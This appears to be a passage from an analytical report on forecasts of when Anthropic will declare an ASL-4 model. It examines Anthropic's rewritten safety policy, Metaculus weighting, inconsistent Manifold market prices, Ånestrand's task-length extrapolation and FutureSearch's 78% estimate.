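But the question is about what Anthropic reports. If it asks when a model first requires ASL-4 safeguards, the statement does not count, because Anthropic's current policy no longer requires them for any model. The statement also does not count if the question asks when a model first reaches a threshold for ASL-4. Anthropic said explicitly that it was not relying on what it had observed from current models, and the day before, it had said that its newest release did not meet the threshold. Deleting the line in the prospectus that said no model had crossed a threshold does not amount to reporting that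 one has.

The recommended security is also weak evidence that Anthropic has declared an ASL-4 model. It is one of the industry recommendations that Anthropic declined to commit to alone, and Anthropic has not announced having such security in place. According to Zinner, Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold.

Even Anthropic's own rules are hard to apply to a determination without a model. The policy calls a model "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the AI research threshold. Anthropic must then obtain a full external review of any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers such a model, and must delay development if it has a clear lead over its competitors and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If no model has crossed the threshold, it is unclear whether either duty applies yet.

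The case against counting the statement is clearly better, and the question should have stayed open on 10 November. METR identified three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026, and the answer could change if Anthropic said that one of them had met the threshold. Anthropic would then have identified a model but still not mentioned ASL-4, and the dispute would be about whether the new threshold can substitute for AI R&D-5.

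On 5 November, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company would report "in the coming weeks" on how fast it was progressing and where it stood under the policy, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). It is unclear whether that report had appeared by 4 December, or whether Metaculus had ruled on the prospectus. The policy also requires a new Risk Report within six months of the last one, by mid-February 2027. In it, Anthropic must discuss whether it believes it has crossed each threshold.

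## What have forecasters predicted, and how have their forecasts moved?

Most forecasts relevant to ASL-4 date from 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its policy, and none draws on more than 13 people. No dated copy of the community prediction for question 38590 is known, so its history is unknown, as is the number of forecasters. The closest substitute is a date on a third-party list, 30 December 2027, which could be a forecast or a deadline.

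### How Metaculus combines date forecasts

Metaculus keeps only the latest forecast from each person and gives newer forecasts more weight. It numbers them from oldest to newest and weights the nth in proportion to e^√n. On a date question, Metaculus uses these weights to combine the forecasters' probability distributions, and it usually reports the median of the result.

This method suits large crowds. On a question with 100 forecasters, about ten have to predict or update before the result changes much. With three forecasters, the newest forecast has 45% of the weight, and with two it has 60%. If the newer of two forecasters is more than 83% sure that the event will happen before a given date, the median falls before that date, whatever the other forecaster thinks.

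Metaculus also withdraws a forecast by default after 10% of the question's lifetime unless the forecaster updates or reaffirms it. The companion question on CBRN-4 runs for ten and a half years, so forecasts from its first week would have expired in July 2026. The estimate could therefore have changed since 2025 even if no forecaster changed their mind.

### The related forecasts

Besides the Metaculus companion questions, two Manifold markets deal with ASL-4 directly. *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-4 or higher* covered announcements up to the end of 2025. Manifold's *When will Anthropic reach or surpass ASL-4 [metaculus]* is the play-money copy of question 38590. Alvin Ånestrand, who writes a newsletter on forecasting AI, gave his timeline in *AI and Biological Risk*. FutureSearch has forecast a broader event.

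| Date of forecast or copy | Source | Question it answers | Forecast | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 January 2025 | Manifold | Will Anthropic announce an ASL-4 model, without hedging, by the end of 2025? | 6% | 9 |
| 3 August 2025 | Manifold | The same | 7% | 13 |
| 2025, after 25 June | Metaculus | When will Anthropic report a system at CBRN-4? | 16 October 2027 | 3 |
| 2025, after 2 July | Metaculus | When will Anthropic report a system at AI R&D-4? | 14 August 2027 | 2 |
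| 2025, after 2 July | Metaculus | When will Anthropic report a system at AI R&D-5? | 22 February 2028 | 2 |
| 2025, August or later | *AI and Biological Risk* | When will AI be able to help experts develop novel biological weapons? | Late 2026 | 1 |
| 13 September 2025 | Manifold | Will Anthropic report reaching ASL-4 before 2028? | 43% | 4 |
| 18 December 2025 | Manifold | The same | 50% | 5 |
| 25 November 2026 | FutureSearch | Will Anthropic make an "ASL-4-equivalent" determination before 21 May 2027? | 78% | 1 |

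Anthropic made no known ASL-4 announcement in 2025, so the traders in the first market were right to think it unlikely. Their price hardly moved between January and August, although the time left fell from almost twelve months to five. At the rate implied by the January price, the chance in August should have been under 3%. Traders may have thought ASL-4 was closer after Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May. But the total traded had risen only from 286 to 321 units of play money, so the price may have been out of date.

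The companion Metaculus questions suggest an earlier date for ASL-4 than the Manifold copy does. Since either CBRN-4 or AI R&D-5 would have led to ASL-4, someone who accepted both Metaculus dates should have expected it by about October 2027, or sooner if a precautionary activation counts. In September 2025, Manifold traders put the chance of ASL-4 before January 2028 at 43%. With only three forecasters on Metaculus and four traders on Manifold, one person could account for the difference.

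### The Manifold market built on the question

Traders in the Manifold copy bet separately on ten deadlines, from "before H1 2026" to "before H2 2030". Taken literally, "before H1 2028" means before 1 January 2028, and "before H2 2028" means before 1 July 2028. In September 2025, traders gave these deadlines probabilities of 43% and 48%, which implies a 5% chance of a declaration in the first half of 2028.

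By 18 December, the chance of a declaration before January 2028 had risen to 50%, while the chance of one before July 2028 was still 48%. These prices cannot both be right, because any declaration that meets the earlier deadline also meets the later one. The contradiction remains even if traders took the labels to mean the end of each half-year.

A trader could have profited from the mistake. If each correct bet paid 100, the trader could have bet 48 on a declaration before July 2028 and 50 against one before January 2028, for a total of 98.

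- If Anthropic makes the declaration before January 2028, the first bet pays 100.
- If it does so between January and June 2028, both bets pay, for a total of 200.
- If it does so later or never, the second bet pays 100.

The trader cannot lose, but the guaranteed profit is only 2 and could take up to two years to arrive. Each bet would also move the prices and shrink the gap. On a busy market someone would probably have taken the profit anyway, but this one had five traders.

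The inconsistency makes it hard to say what date the market was predicting. In September, the 50% point fell between July 2028 (48%) and January 2029 (52%), so the median was about October 2028. The December prices give a median of January 2028, nine months earlier, if the new 50% price is right, but still October 2028 if it is a mistake.

Only two other probabilities had changed. The chance of a declaration before July 2027 rose from 29% to 35%, and the chance of one before July 2026 fell from 14% to 12%. The chance of one before January 2026 was 6%, the same as in September, although that deadline was now two weeks away. Between the two copies, the market gained one trader and the total traded rose from 845 to 884 units. Manifold gives new users 1,000 units, so one newcomer could have traded more than all the market's traders combined.

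A market this small reflects at best the views of a few people. They saw roughly even odds of a declaration by 2028 and a 37% chance that it would come after mid-2030 or never. The rise from 43% to 50% is too weak to show that opinion had shifted.

### Ånestrand's forecast from task length

In 2025, Ånestrand forecast when AI would be able to help experts develop novel biological weapons, which he equated with CBRN-4, rather than when Anthropic would announce an ASL-4 model. His median date was late 2026. There were too few tests of how much AI helps experts to show a trend, so he used METR's "time horizon" instead. This is the length of software task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person.

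GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Time horizons had been doubling roughly every four months since 2024. Two more doublings would take them past eight hours by about April 2026, but a model with an eight-hour horizon would still fail half of its eight-hour tasks. The horizon for 80% success had historically been about a quarter as long as the horizon for 50% success, so Ånestrand added two more doublings and arrived at December 2026. He thought it reasonable that a system that could complete complex eight-hour expert tasks fairly reliably could give experts the help in question.

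The calculation is reasonable if the trend holds, but the inference from software to biology is much weaker. Ånestrand acknowledged this, calling measures from other fields "at best very weak proxies" for biological risk. He was also unsure how much help should count as significant.

His date is about ten months earlier than the Metaculus estimate for CBRN-4. But the Metaculus forecasters were predicting when Anthropic would report the ability, which could be well after a model first had it, so he didn't necessarily expect faster progress than they did.

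It is now late 2026, but there is no clear way to check the forecast. FutureSearch reports that errors of scientific judgement still keep Claude Mythos 5.2 below CB-2, but a model below CB-2 could have the ability Ånestrand described.

### FutureSearch's 78%

FutureSearch's forecast is the only one in the table made after the policy was rewritten. It appears to come from the company's automated research tool, not a group of forecasters. No earlier value is known, but according to the explanation, two considerations "marginally increased" the estimate, so there may have been a slightly lower figure before it.

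The question resolves to YES if Anthropic activates equivalent safeguards or says a model has crossed the CB-2, automated AI R&D or "Cyber Tier 2" threshold. Cyber Tier 2 covers cyberattack ability and comes from a separate Anthropic framework. FutureSearch did not count the November prospectus, which named no model.

It considered the safeguards the most likely route, especially the monitoring and security research that Anthropic plans at the AI research threshold. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets targets of 1 January 2027 for comprehensive monitoring and 15 January for a framework on the pace of AI development. Anthropic could then announce in the Risk Report due around February that the measures were in place.

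FutureSearch thought a finding about a particular model was less likely. Mythos 5.2 was Anthropic's strongest model yet at cyber tasks, but it remained in the lower cyber tier because it could not carry out novel attacks on its own. Anthropic was also increasingly assessing AI research at the company level, so a new model was less likely to trigger a declaration by itself.

The forecast's main weakness is the word "equivalent". Anthropic's current policy does not group monitoring and security research into a tier, so someone would have to decide whether they amount to next-tier safeguards. FutureSearch acknowledged that Anthropic might call them policy updates, especially now that having public shareholders may make it more careful about formal declarations. It also listed a late Risk Report and another change in terminology as risks.

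FutureSearch's 78% is therefore best read as an upper limit on the chance of an ASL-4 declaration by the same date, not as an estimate for question 38590. A declaration that a model requires ASL-4 safeguards would almost certainly satisfy FutureSearch's criteria, but many announcements could satisfy them without mentioning ASL-4. FutureSearch did not say how much lower the chance of an ASL-4 declaration might be.

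### Expected abilities and expected declarations

A forecast of an ASL-4 declaration combines the probability that Anthropic's models become capable enough to raise the issue with the probability that Anthropic then makes a statement that meets the question's criteria. That second probability was high until the February 2026 rewrite, after which no test result obliged Anthropic to declare ASL-4.

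The overall forecast can therefore fall even as people expect faster progress. As an invented example, a forecaster in 2025 might have given the ability a 60% chance of arriving by 2028, and Anthropic an 85% chance of then declaring ASL-4, which gives 51% overall. After the rewrite, the same person might raise the first figure to 85% but cut the second to 20%, which gives 17% overall.

Some forecasters did change their expectations about AI ability around that time. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* tracks predictions of when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, meaning a system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. Three forecasters who worked on *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, moved their dates later during 2025. Two of them then moved their dates earlier in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic rewrote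 its policy that same quarter, which made an ASL-4 declaration less likely even as these two came to expect powerful systems sooner.

The earlier Manifold market on ASL-3 shows how much a question's wording alone can affect its forecasts. The market was at 65% in January 2025, before Opus 4, and at 89% in copies from early August and late October. But Ånestrand, writing no earlier than August, quoted 37% for the same question. Opus 4 was public by then, so the traders' dispute over precautionary activation is a more likely reason for the gap than a change in their view of the model's abilities.

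The forecast for AI R&D-5 has the same problem. Two people expected Anthropic to report in February 2028 that a system had reached this threshold. In November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold that replaced it. If the two thresholds are comparable, the forecasters underestimated the pace of AI research. Their date could still be right, because the question they answered requires Anthropic to report that a system has reached the old threshold.

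Metaculus can annul a question if events overturn one of the question's key assumptions, and it then scores nobody's forecast. A forecaster who expected Metaculus to annul question 38590 because of the new policy would have no reason to move their date later, since their forecast would count only if the question wasn't annulled. The median could therefore stay the same even if forecasters seriously doubted that Anthropic will ever declare a model ASL-4.
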